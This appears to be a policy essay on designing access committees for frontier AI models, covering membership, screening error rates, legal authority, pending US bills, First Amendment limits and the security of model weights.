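NIH updated its security standards for genomic data in July 2024 and set minimum conditions for software developers who need access. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The bar also ended projects already under way, a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The bar covers data on subjects from cancer to adolescent brain development.

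The legal background is a 2024 executive order and a Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, four days after NIH's bar. In October, NIH extended the restriction to human tissue and other samples, with limited exceptions, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025).

NIH's ban depends on where an institution is, so a Chinese scientist at a university in Boston can still apply while an American working in Shanghai cannot. This is much easier to enforce than the nationality test in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because NIH already knows which institution signed each request. The ban is still crude, since a careful cancer hospital in Beijing loses its access because of its government, and NIH has little chance of checking whether files already downloaded there have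 been deleted.

In December 2025 NIH proposed to extend controlled access to more kinds of human data, including brain scans and individual results from clinical trials. The draft (NIH 2025), open for comment until 18 March 2026, would require a database outside NIH to review requests in advance, confirm applicants' identities, apply the country restrictions and meet a recognised security standard. A database that only requires users to register would not count as controlled. By that standard, an AI company that checked a photo ID but did not ask about the intended use would not have controlled access either.

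The draft also refers to a recommendation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIH proactively monitor whether researchers follow the security rules. This suggests that NIH had relied too heavily on researchers' promises. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published by Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, set out the British government's expectations in July.

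NIH already supports one service that resembles API access. A researcher with incomplete genetic readings can upload them to a server, which fills in the gaps by comparing them with genomes from controlled studies. The researcher gets the completed readings back without seeing anyone else's genome, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH does not let approved users build such servers. It has asked whether it should allow this if the server can resist attempts to extract the underlying genomes and a federal agency runs or pays for it.

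The same concern applies to AI models trained on the data. NIH has restricted the use of controlled data for generative AI, as the University of Pittsburgh told its researchers. UK Biobank's oversight committee thought there was a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records. The weights would then amount to another copy of the data, and a researcher could take them away in a file labelled as results.

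### Handling requests in volume

UK Biobank has approved thousands of projects, and some committees receive more than 100 requests a month. Committees could not handle this volume if they debated each request from scratch, so they rely on standard contracts, fixed eligibility criteria, and consent terms already written by others. Of the 42 studies on Dementias Platform UK in 2020, 38 accepted its standard legal agreements and 28 accepted its streamlined application process.

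*The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* (2018) describes how a European research consortium handled its partners' requests for data. A small executive group looked at every request and immediately approved those that clearly fitted the rules. Harder ones went to a larger committee and, if necessary, to the management board. Some members of the executive group had also written the rules, so they could spot a request they had not anticipated and propose a rule change.

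Researchers are also considering software for the routine part of review. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) examined what would help or hinder committees in adopting it. Software should be fairly good at comparing a stated purpose with a list of permitted uses. It can't detect whether the applicant is lying about the purpose, but a committee reading the same form has much the same difficulty.

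An AI access committee could handle most API requests this way, though approving requests might take less work than checking what users do afterwards. UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff to check by hand everything its researchers take off the platform. It is instead buying an automated system, which it expects to have in the first half of 2027.

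## How an access committee would be composed and decide

Anyone setting up an access committee for frontier models must decide who will sit on it, who will appoint the members, and whether the committee or someone else will make the final decision. The existing and proposed bodies described so far differ on all three points. In the table, a dash marks a detail not specified in the published accounts.

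| Case | Who sits | Who appoints them | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford board (2022 proposal) | Developers, academics, civil society | Not specified | The developer | None | None | Most of the process, by default |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Company staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Targets of two days or two weeks, none for the top tier | None outside the company | Requirements for each tier |
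| US trusted partners | Officials and the developer | No committee | The government and the developer together | None | None | Neither the criteria nor the list |
| US export licensing | Officials from four departments | Their departments | The committee's chair, or a majority at higher levels | 90 days in all, with pauses | To the head of the licensing bureau | The procedure |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | The European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Two weeks to act on an alert | – | Opinions and declarations of interest |
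| RAC | Scientists, with more lay members from 1978 | The US government | The NIH Director | – | – | Open meetings |
| WHO smallpox committee | Virologists and other specialists | WHO | A scientific subcommittee, for live-virus studies | – | – | Members' names and meeting reports |
| US select agents | Officials | Their agencies | The agencies | – | For people barred after the FBI check | Yearly statistics |
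| dbGaP | NIH staff | NIH | The committee | – | – | – |

Outside experts usually advise staff and officials, who make most of the decisions. The smallpox subcommittee is a partial exception, because its scientists can approve a study themselves, but only two laboratories ever apply. The reason is probably accountability, since an official is easier for a minister or a court to question than a professor who serves a few days a year.

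Applicants can formally appeal only under export licensing and the select agent rules, where going ahead without permission is illegal. Only the trusted-partner scheme chooses users without publishing any criteria.

### Expertise and seats

Earlier proposals for AI review boards are of limited help in choosing members. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) notes that some of them discuss membership and meetings, but none is based on observing a working board. A more useful way to choose members is to start from an access request and ask what the committee would need to know to decide on it.

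Suppose a water utility wants to use a model with loosened safeguards to attack its own control systems and find their flaws. Someone on the committee has to know what this version of the model can do. A security specialist has to judge whether an intruder could reach the model through the utility's network. An engineer who has run such systems can say whether a mock attack might cut off people's water, and whether a weaker model would be enough. A vaccine laboratory's request would need a biologist instead of the engineer.

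This suggests a small permanent committee, with a larger pool of specialists who join it for cases in their field. The EU panel has the breadth, but 31 votes would be far too many for a routine request. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets a minimum of three people for a related decision, whether AI safety researchers may withhold dangerous material from publication. They are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. That is a manageable size, although the lead researcher is judging their own case.

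*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) outlines a committee of five to seven members for a different task, judging whether AI laboratories have properly explained who can stop them. It would include one member each from AI safety research; a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health; institutional investment; law or supervision; and a sector that uses AI. An access committee could use most of this list, but it would need an information security specialist more than an investor.

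It is harder to decide whether developers should have seats. Liang and colleagues wanted them on the Stanford board so that it would not lose touch with reality, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues would give no seat to any laboratory being judged. A developer can share its knowledge without voting, by giving evidence and commenting on the draft decision. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the organisation see the judgment before publication and that its reply appear beside it, unchanged. A seat for "industry" would be worse than a seat for the developer concerned, because a Google employee could then read the plans of Anthropic's prospective customers and vote on them.

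At least two members should represent the public and smaller requesters. A nurse or the manager of a rural utility may not follow every technical argument, but either could ask why if the last 20 approvals had all gone to large companies.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, hope to, or depend on one for access. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who stay at universities often rely on company partnerships for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. She wants a network of independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding. Such a network would help but would take years to build, and a committee that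 waited for experts without ties to AI companies would have few members.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests for frontier models. The centres' staff would also be plausible committee members. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from developers. But they do depend on the Defense Department, a large user of AI, so the committee could not draw all its experts from them.

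A workable rule would bar anyone who receives a salary from a frontier developer or owns its shares, but allow past employment, as the EU does. Members would declare their other ties and stay out of cases involving an organisation that had paid them in the past year. That could disqualify half of a small committee from a case about OpenAI, which is another reason to have a pool.

The committee must also watch for conflicts of interest between reviewers and requesters. A professor who reviews a proposal to study a model's internals may be working on the same question, and could delay a rival or copy the idea. Journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, but an access committee can't do this, because much of its job is to find out who the requester is. The requester should at least be able to object to a reviewer before the review begins.

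Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a cooling-off period before a supervisor's staff could join a laboratory, but they do not say how long it should last. A year seems reasonable for full-time staff, but part-time members would probably refuse to serve if a few paid days a month meant giving up their next job.

### Clearance, terms and funding

Some of the evidence about a model's hacking abilities will be secret. If every member needed a security clearance, the committee would lose most foreign experts and many academics. Instead, two or three cleared members could read the secret evidence and give their colleagues an unclassified conclusion, for instance that the model can attack a certain kind of industrial controller. The other members would have to trust them, but that is better than the whole committee having to trust the agency that ran the tests.

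The recent history of the US government's testing centre, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows why members need secure terms. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Under the term sheet in *Who Can Say No?*, members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. AI changes a lot in three years, so the specialists in the pool should probably rotate more often than the permanent members.

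The testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An access committee could cost less if it only read applications, but it would also need staff to check identities, inspect security and follow up on approvals. Those staff would have considerable influence because they would decide which cases the members saw, so the members should review a random sample of the cases that staff settled alone.

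Rosenbacke and colleagues would fund their body through a levy on laboratories and large investors, with two years of funding committed before the first judgment and no contributor paying more than 20%. The cap limits the harm a single angry funder could do, but it also requires at least five contributors, and there are few frontier developers. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid equally and two withdrew, the other four would each have to pay 25%, which is above the cap, so the investors or a government would need to cover part of the cost.

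### Five tests of the procedure

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a government may reasonably review frontier models before release. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out how the US framework works, and poses five questions to test this. The same questions can be asked of an access committee, though someone requesting access sometimes needs a different answer than a developer does.

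She first asks what makes a model covered. The government should publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will face review. The American government did something similar for decades with its export rules, publishing limits on the strength of encryption but keeping its methods of assessment secret. A threshold for training computation is easy to publish, and the EU's is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. De Mooy would use such a threshold only as a first screen, because developers can stay just below it and later training can add abilities without crossing it. The committee should also give requesters a list of the models, versions and forms of access that need its approval, so that nobody applies unnecessarily.

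The second question is how long a review can last. President Trump settled on 30 days in Executive Order 14409, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). De Mooy objects that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. She wants the model released at the end unless the government names a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons.

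If the committee misses its deadline, the default outcome should depend on whether the developer can undo a mistake. Release by default makes sense when the developer could otherwise have launched the model on its own. It would be reckless for a request for a copy of the weights, because an attacker would only need to apply when the committee was busy. An overdue request for an API account could lead to provisional access with a small quota, while an overdue request for weights could go to a second panel with its own short deadline.

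Third, De Mooy asks who decides on access, and by what criteria. The US scheme still had no published criteria when she wrote in August. The decision-maker was also in dispute. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC in July that the White House did not approve releases. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small utility that supplies a hospital could then qualify on the same terms as a large one.

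The fourth question is how to correct mistakes. De Mooy wants written notice of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with secrets removed only where necessary, and an appeal to a different authority. She is writing about developers, but a requester who is refused access needs the same things. Under Navaie's procedure, a challenge goes to a newly convened committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. An entirely new panel would be better where the pool is large enough, since any original members may want to defend their decision.

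Finally, she proposes publishing yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and giving the public prompt notice of any restriction. A failure to report would have consequences, starting with a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general. The concern is realistic, because the US testing centre stopped publishing its assessments this year and members of Congress had to ask why. An access committee should also publish how many requests it refused and how many refusals it reversed on appeal. A high reversal rate would show that the first reviews were careless, while a rate near zero could mean that they were good or that the appeal was a formality.

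### A register of decisions

Yearly figures can't show how the committee reached a particular decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories keep a register for this purpose. Before acting, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out.

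The register was designed for a laboratory's own choices, such as whether to release a model, but it fits access decisions well. In a hypothetical case, a university team asks for six months with hosted weights. The developer describes its secure environment and the university describes its network. A reviewer objects that the team shares its computers with another department, so the chair approves the request on condition that the team uses separate machines. The register entry records that the developer can end access within minutes but cannot take back what the team has learned. Six months later, staff add that the project produced two papers and no incidents. If the team then asks for an extension, the next panel can see the first panel's concerns.

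People disagree about whose names to publish. Navaie would name every committee member who signs a restriction, so that anyone challenging it knows whom to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the decision-maker's name but keep objectors' names with the supervisor, so that a junior employee can object safely. The second arrangement seems safer for an access committee, because an attacker who was refused access might try to threaten or bribe a reviewer, and publishing the chair's name is enough to make somebody answerable.

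The register also has to protect members who approve a sensible request that turns out badly. If they are blamed only for approvals that lead to harm, they will refuse anything doubtful, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by what the members knew when they made it and whether they answered warnings in writing.

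Navaie puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold research material. They must describe the threat, the likely harm, the possible safeguards, the level of restriction and the date for reconsidering it, and leaving out any of these is a reason to reject the restriction. An access committee could apply this rule to API accounts and have to justify each refusal, but anyone requesting a copy of the weights should have to make the case for getting it.

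### Screening many requesters

Even a good reviewer makes many mistakes when nearly every requester is honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people ask for access, ten of them intend harm, and a review catches 90% of the malicious requesters but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. The review would stop nine malicious requesters and refuse about 500 honest ones.

The review stops nine of the ten attackers but also refuses about 500 of the 9,990 legitimate requesters. Only about one in 57 of the people it refuses is an attacker, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, and developers should not treat a shared list of refusals as a blacklist.

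Whether this is a good bargain depends on the harm. Call the harm from admitting one attacker H and the cost of refusing one legitimate requester C. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, it is worthwhile if

9H > 499.5C, or H > 55.5C.

Sending the weights of a dangerous model to an attacker could easily be more than 56 times as bad as turning away one researcher. Giving the attacker an ordinary API account may not be that much worse than turning away a researcher, especially if the attacker can download an open model of similar ability.

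The voting rule affects both kinds of error. Suppose three reviewers read every request, each as accurate as before and making mistakes independently.

| Rule | Attackers admitted, on average | Legitimate requesters refused | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1 | About 500 | 10,000 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 0.3 | About 72 | 30,000 |
| Three reviewers, any one can refuse | 0.01 | About 1,425 | 30,000 |

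A majority of three does better than one reviewer on both counts but takes three times the work. The real improvement would be smaller than the table shows, because three people who read the same forged letter will probably all believe it. Reviewers would come closer to the table's figures if they checked different things, for example if one phoned the employer and another inspected the network. A majority vote seems right for access that the developer can withdraw. For a copy of the weights, each member could have a veto if they explain it in writing.

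#### Tiers and standing approvals

Tiers reduce wrongful refusals by taking most people out of the review. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 requesters need only the model with its safeguards on, and can have it after an automatic identity check. The other 1,000 want the dangerous abilities, and all ten attackers are among them. With a single reviewer of the same accuracy, one attacker still gets through, but the number of legitimate requesters refused falls from about 500 to about 50. This works only if the safeguards on the ordinary version hold.

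Standing approvals reduce the reading further. If 600 of the remaining 1,000 work for 30 institutions, the committee can vet the institutions and let each one vouch for its staff, which leaves 430 files to read instead of 1,000. But wrongly refusing one institution shuts out 20 people on average. A wrong approval can also admit people the committee has never considered, as happened when unregistered users at two Chinese hospitals got into UK Biobank through colleagues' accounts.

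A standing approval should therefore name the permitted uses and expire, perhaps after a year or when a considerably stronger model replaces the one the committee reviewed. It should also cover the institution's AI agents, which can keep using a model after the person who started them has left. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose, no more permissions than it needs and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they call the figure rough and a vendor of control tools paid for the survey.

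### Capture, delay, false confidence and incumbents

A committee can become too close to the industry or to the government. Hatheway objected in May to a plan for a working group that the companies under review would help to run, and the staff of the US testing centre now have reason to wonder whether the White House will like their findings. The best protection is to ensure that the people who appoint members do not also pay them or decide their cases. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the US framework on similar grounds, because the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Even with these powers separated, the committee would still depend on developers for much of its evidence. It can reduce this dependence by testing models itself, and should record whenever a developer refuses to allow this.

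Delay is a more serious problem for defenders than for attackers, who may have other tools. A bank that waits three months for a model could suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent. Tiers and deadlines would solve most of this problem, because the committee would spend its time on a few hundred cases instead of thousands. They do not help in an emergency, so the chair, acting alone, should be able to grant a few days' access, with a full review afterwards. This power should not extend to copies of the weights.

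People may also trust an approval too much. The check is imperfect, and in the example above one attacker passes it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the market to read even their modest exercise, which would issue no certificates, as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem. An access committee could measure its own errors by sending itself mock applications, some benign and some malicious, without warning the reviewers. This would replace the invented 90% and 5% with real estimates. Developers would still need to monitor approved users, since some will lie convincingly and others will change their plans.

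The last objection is that large companies will do best under any such system. They can afford lawyers and secure offices, and a standing approval is worth more to a firm with thousands of employees. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), has warned that safety rules could become an anti-competitive "moat". Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest laboratories absorb most easily. Shared services and lighter rules for less capable models would reduce this advantage.

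The most useful shared service for requesters would be a secure environment that small laboratories could use without building their own. The committee could also let a researcher with no track record begin with a narrow project and earn wider access as she builds one. It should publish approval rates separately for large organisations, small ones and individuals, because a high overall rate could hide that nearly all refusals went to people without a well-known employer.

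## The powers and safeguards a committee would need

Even with well-chosen members and short deadlines, an access committee may achieve little if a developer ignores its decisions or an approved holder lets the weights leak. The Stanford board could only have advised developers, whereas an American laboratory must by law register before obtaining plague bacteria. Most of the other bodies have powers somewhere between these two.

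### Five sources of authority

The table starts with the source of authority that is easiest to refuse and ends with the hardest.

| Source | Example | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The Stanford board | Developers that care about their reputation | Any developer willing to ignore the advice |
| Contract | UK Biobank's agreements | Anyone who signs, in any country | Anyone who doesn't sign |
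| Funding conditions | NIH's rules on recombinant DNA | Every institution that takes the money | Work paid for entirely by others |
| Export law | The June 2026 order against Anthropic | Companies that send controlled items to foreigners | Transfers between Americans at home, and published material |
| Statutory licence | The select agent rules | Everyone in the country | People and companies abroad |

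Persuasion works better when the person asking has legal powers in reserve. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic restricted the British institute's access, after informal requests from the US government. An academic panel without such powers would probably not have got the same response.

Contracts can apply more widely than their place in the table suggests. A university in Nairobi that signs a contract to use hosted weights accepts the same terms as one in Boston, even though an American statute might not apply to it. A developer could also sign a contract with the committee to follow its decisions for three years. A court could enforce that contract, so the committee would have binding authority without any new law. But the developer could refuse to sign, or let the contract expire after a decision it disliked.

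The threat of losing research grants would not influence a frontier developer, but governments also buy AI models. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law includes a "procurement gate", as Khan (2026) calls it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This is presumably a rule that agencies buy only from developers that meet the safety requirements. A similar rule could favour developers that follow an access committee's decisions, though it would not affect developers with no American government customers.

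Export law is well suited to controlling model weights sent abroad, but the Commerce Department removed its category for them in November and would have to list them again. Only a statute could stop one American company from giving weights to another when both want the transfer.

### What the committee must be able to do

A committee whose decisions are binding would need to see the model and its test results, refuse requests or attach conditions, inspect the holders it approves, suspend access in an emergency, and penalise breaches. A contract between the developer and the requester can provide a weaker version of each power.

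Suppose a drug company holds a copy of a model's weights, and the committee hears that a contractor has taken a second copy. If the contract allows inspections but the company refuses one, the developer has to sue, and the copy may be gone before a judge hears the case. Under a law like the select agent rules, an inspector could arrive unannounced. The company could also face a fine set by law, whereas a court awarding damages for breach of contract would first have to estimate the financial loss from the leak.

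In the United States, a committee would need new legislation to use any of these powers on a developer or domestic holder without its consent. The European Commission already has several of these powers over developers, but it cannot choose who uses their models.

American law also limits who can make the binding decision. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people who exercise significant federal authority must be officers appointed as the Constitution requires, by the President, a court or the head of a department. Congress therefore couldn't give the power to a committee chosen by universities. The Secretary of Commerce could appoint the members, or an official could make the final decision on the committee's advice. An advisory committee would be easier to set up, and the law could preserve its influence by requiring the official to publish reasons for departing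 from its recommendation.

### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The centre would set voluntary standards and license private auditors to examine the largest developers. The bill would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

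The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no power to block a model's release. It does include a rare duty to grant access, which would require large developers to let eligible maintainers of critical open-source software use their models for security work. If Congress passed that clause, someone would have to decide which maintainers are eligible, and a committee could do it.

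OpenAI's blueprint, published the same week, would go further on testing. Once the centre had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. But the centre could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan concludes that this is not really a gate, and that the requirement would bind least when the centre was busiest. She suggests a limited extension after a missed deadline instead of automatic permission. She also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors when only about five companies train frontier models, since government staff could examine that many directly. OpenAI's reason for withholding the power to block releases is fair, since that power would let a single agency decide what the public may use. But publishing a warning does not stop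 a release, and liability afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict such a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent risk that a single incident of certain kinds would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

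The order could apply to particular people, uses or channels of access, so the Secretary could cut off one group of users and leave the rest connected. Lutnick's first letter in June did not have that effect in practice. The bill would also make such an order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order, since Lutnick could say he was acting for a different reason, the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

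Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would not need an expert committee's approval. Expert panels would only advise on licences for the private bodies that verify developers' safety work. These private bodies could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

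A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

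| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | Power to stop use | Largest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | None listed | $1 million a day |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Commerce testing centre, plus private assessors | None | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day |
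| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security receives incident reports | Slowdown or shutdown orders | $20 million a day |

None of the four appears to let anyone inspect a customer that holds the weights, or let a refused requester appeal. The hearing in the FRONTIER Act is for the developer, so a hospital that lost access under an emergency order would have to rely on the developer to argue its case. Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could vote to open an investigation but could not enforce anything, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

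Congress had not passed any of these bills by the start of December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. According to her new summary, the bill would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet released the text. Ted Lieu, an incoming Democratic leader in the House, wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

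### The free-speech objection

A law that required a licence to publish weights would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens. The closest cases concern encryption software, which the government once classed as a weapon under its export rules.

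When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, asked to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

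*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. A different appeals court heard his case and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and is not much broader than necessary. A third court used similar reasoning in 2001 to uphold an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

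Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because nobody reads them to follow an argument and most people who download them want to run the model. Still, scientists publish weights so that others can check their findings, and a court might see a ban on publishing them as a limit on scientific communication. The courts do not seem to have settled the question.

If publishing weights counts as speech, a licensing law may need the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, though Maryland conceded that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure was unfair. Under the ruling, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court,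 and the court must then decide promptly.

The government would answer that it was judging what a model can do, regardless of the opinions in its output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedure for park permits because the city granted them without regard to what people planned to say. The government's argument is fairly strong for a model that can attack power stations, but weaker if officials object to the information in a model's answers.

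The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would fit *Freedman* poorly if the Secretary used one to stop publication. Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March and asks for a hearing on 11 March. The Secretary has until 10 April to decide and can then issue a renewable 90-day final order. A court could hear ordinary objections only after the final order, although it could consider earlier whether the section itself is constitutional. The Secretary must justify the order at the hearing, but the Secretary's own officer may preside. The developer, not the government, must then go to court. A six-week delay is tolerable when a company can switch an API back on afterwards, but it is harder to justify for a publisher who turns out to have had a right to publish.

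A committee that reviewed publication would therefore be legally safest if it carried the burden of proof and had to go to court itself after refusing permission to publish. It could be stricter with someone who asks for a copy of another company's private weights, because the First Amendment does not generally entitle anyone to a company's confidential files.

### Security levels and revocation

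A legally sound refusal achieves little if the refused party can steal the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | An opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
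| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's spy agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND considered the fifth level out of reach in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

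There is little public evidence of the security levels developers have reached since then. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on outgoing traffic that make it hard to remove a large file unnoticed. It did not claim that these protections would stop sophisticated state attackers, which suggests roughly RAND's third level. No developer appears to have published an outside audit that places it at the fourth or fifth level. The Great American AI Act draft would have Congress's auditors assess whether existing protections for weights are sufficient, so its sponsors apparently do not assume that they are.

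The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they secure unpublished weights, and officials would set minimum requirements for these plans. A university would not become a developer by storing a copy of the weights, so the committee would have to set the university's security conditions itself. It should normally require security at least as strong as the developer's, because a thief would otherwise target the university. Few universities could meet that condition, so most university researchers would have to work with hosted weights.

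A hosted environment protects the weights only if it checks what leaves, which UK Biobank's platform did not do. The host could limit the size of outgoing files, require a second person to approve large ones, and log each session.

The committee also has to decide who may read the logs. A researcher looking for faults in a developer's model may not want the developer to see every test, but the committee needs a record in case something goes missing. A neutral host could keep the logs and open them only after an alarm or by agreement.

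Revocation is quick with an API or hosted weights, and the committee could check this by having the developer close a practice account without warning. With delivered weights, the holder has to delete every copy, including any altered versions. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover a model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another, as well as a later model trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. An access agreement could define covered models the same way, so that a holder could not keep a lightly retrained copy and call it a new model.

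### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Even a small risk at each holder adds up. Suppose each holder has an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year. The chance that none of *n* holders leaks them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table uses two assumed values of *p*, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Holders | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance | Yearly risk if each has a 0.1% chance |
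|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | About 10% | About 1% |
| 100 | About 63% | About 10% |

If each holder carried a 1% yearly risk, the committee could approve at most five holders while keeping the combined yearly risk below 5%. At 0.1% each, it could approve 51. Cutting each holder's risk to a tenth therefore allows about ten times as many holders.

The risk also builds up over time. If each of ten holders has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 40%. Leaks matter much less once an open model of similar ability appears, but even if that happens after nine months, 100 holders would have about a 53% chance of at least one leak before then.

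Some holders would be less careful than others. If 99 holders each had a 0.1% chance of a leak in a given year and one careless holder had a 20% chance, the yearly risk of at least one leak would be about 28%. Without the careless holder it would be about 9%. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on the weakest holders. The holders' risks would also be partly correlated. If each holder's own risk stayed the same, this would make a year with at least one leak less likely than the table suggests, but a single flaw in software that every holder used could expose every site at once.

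Security is a strong argument for hosted weights. If 100 teams work at one secure site, a thief has one place to attack instead of 100. Each team still adds some risk, but the host can watch all of them and end their access together.

### Foreign requesters and public weights

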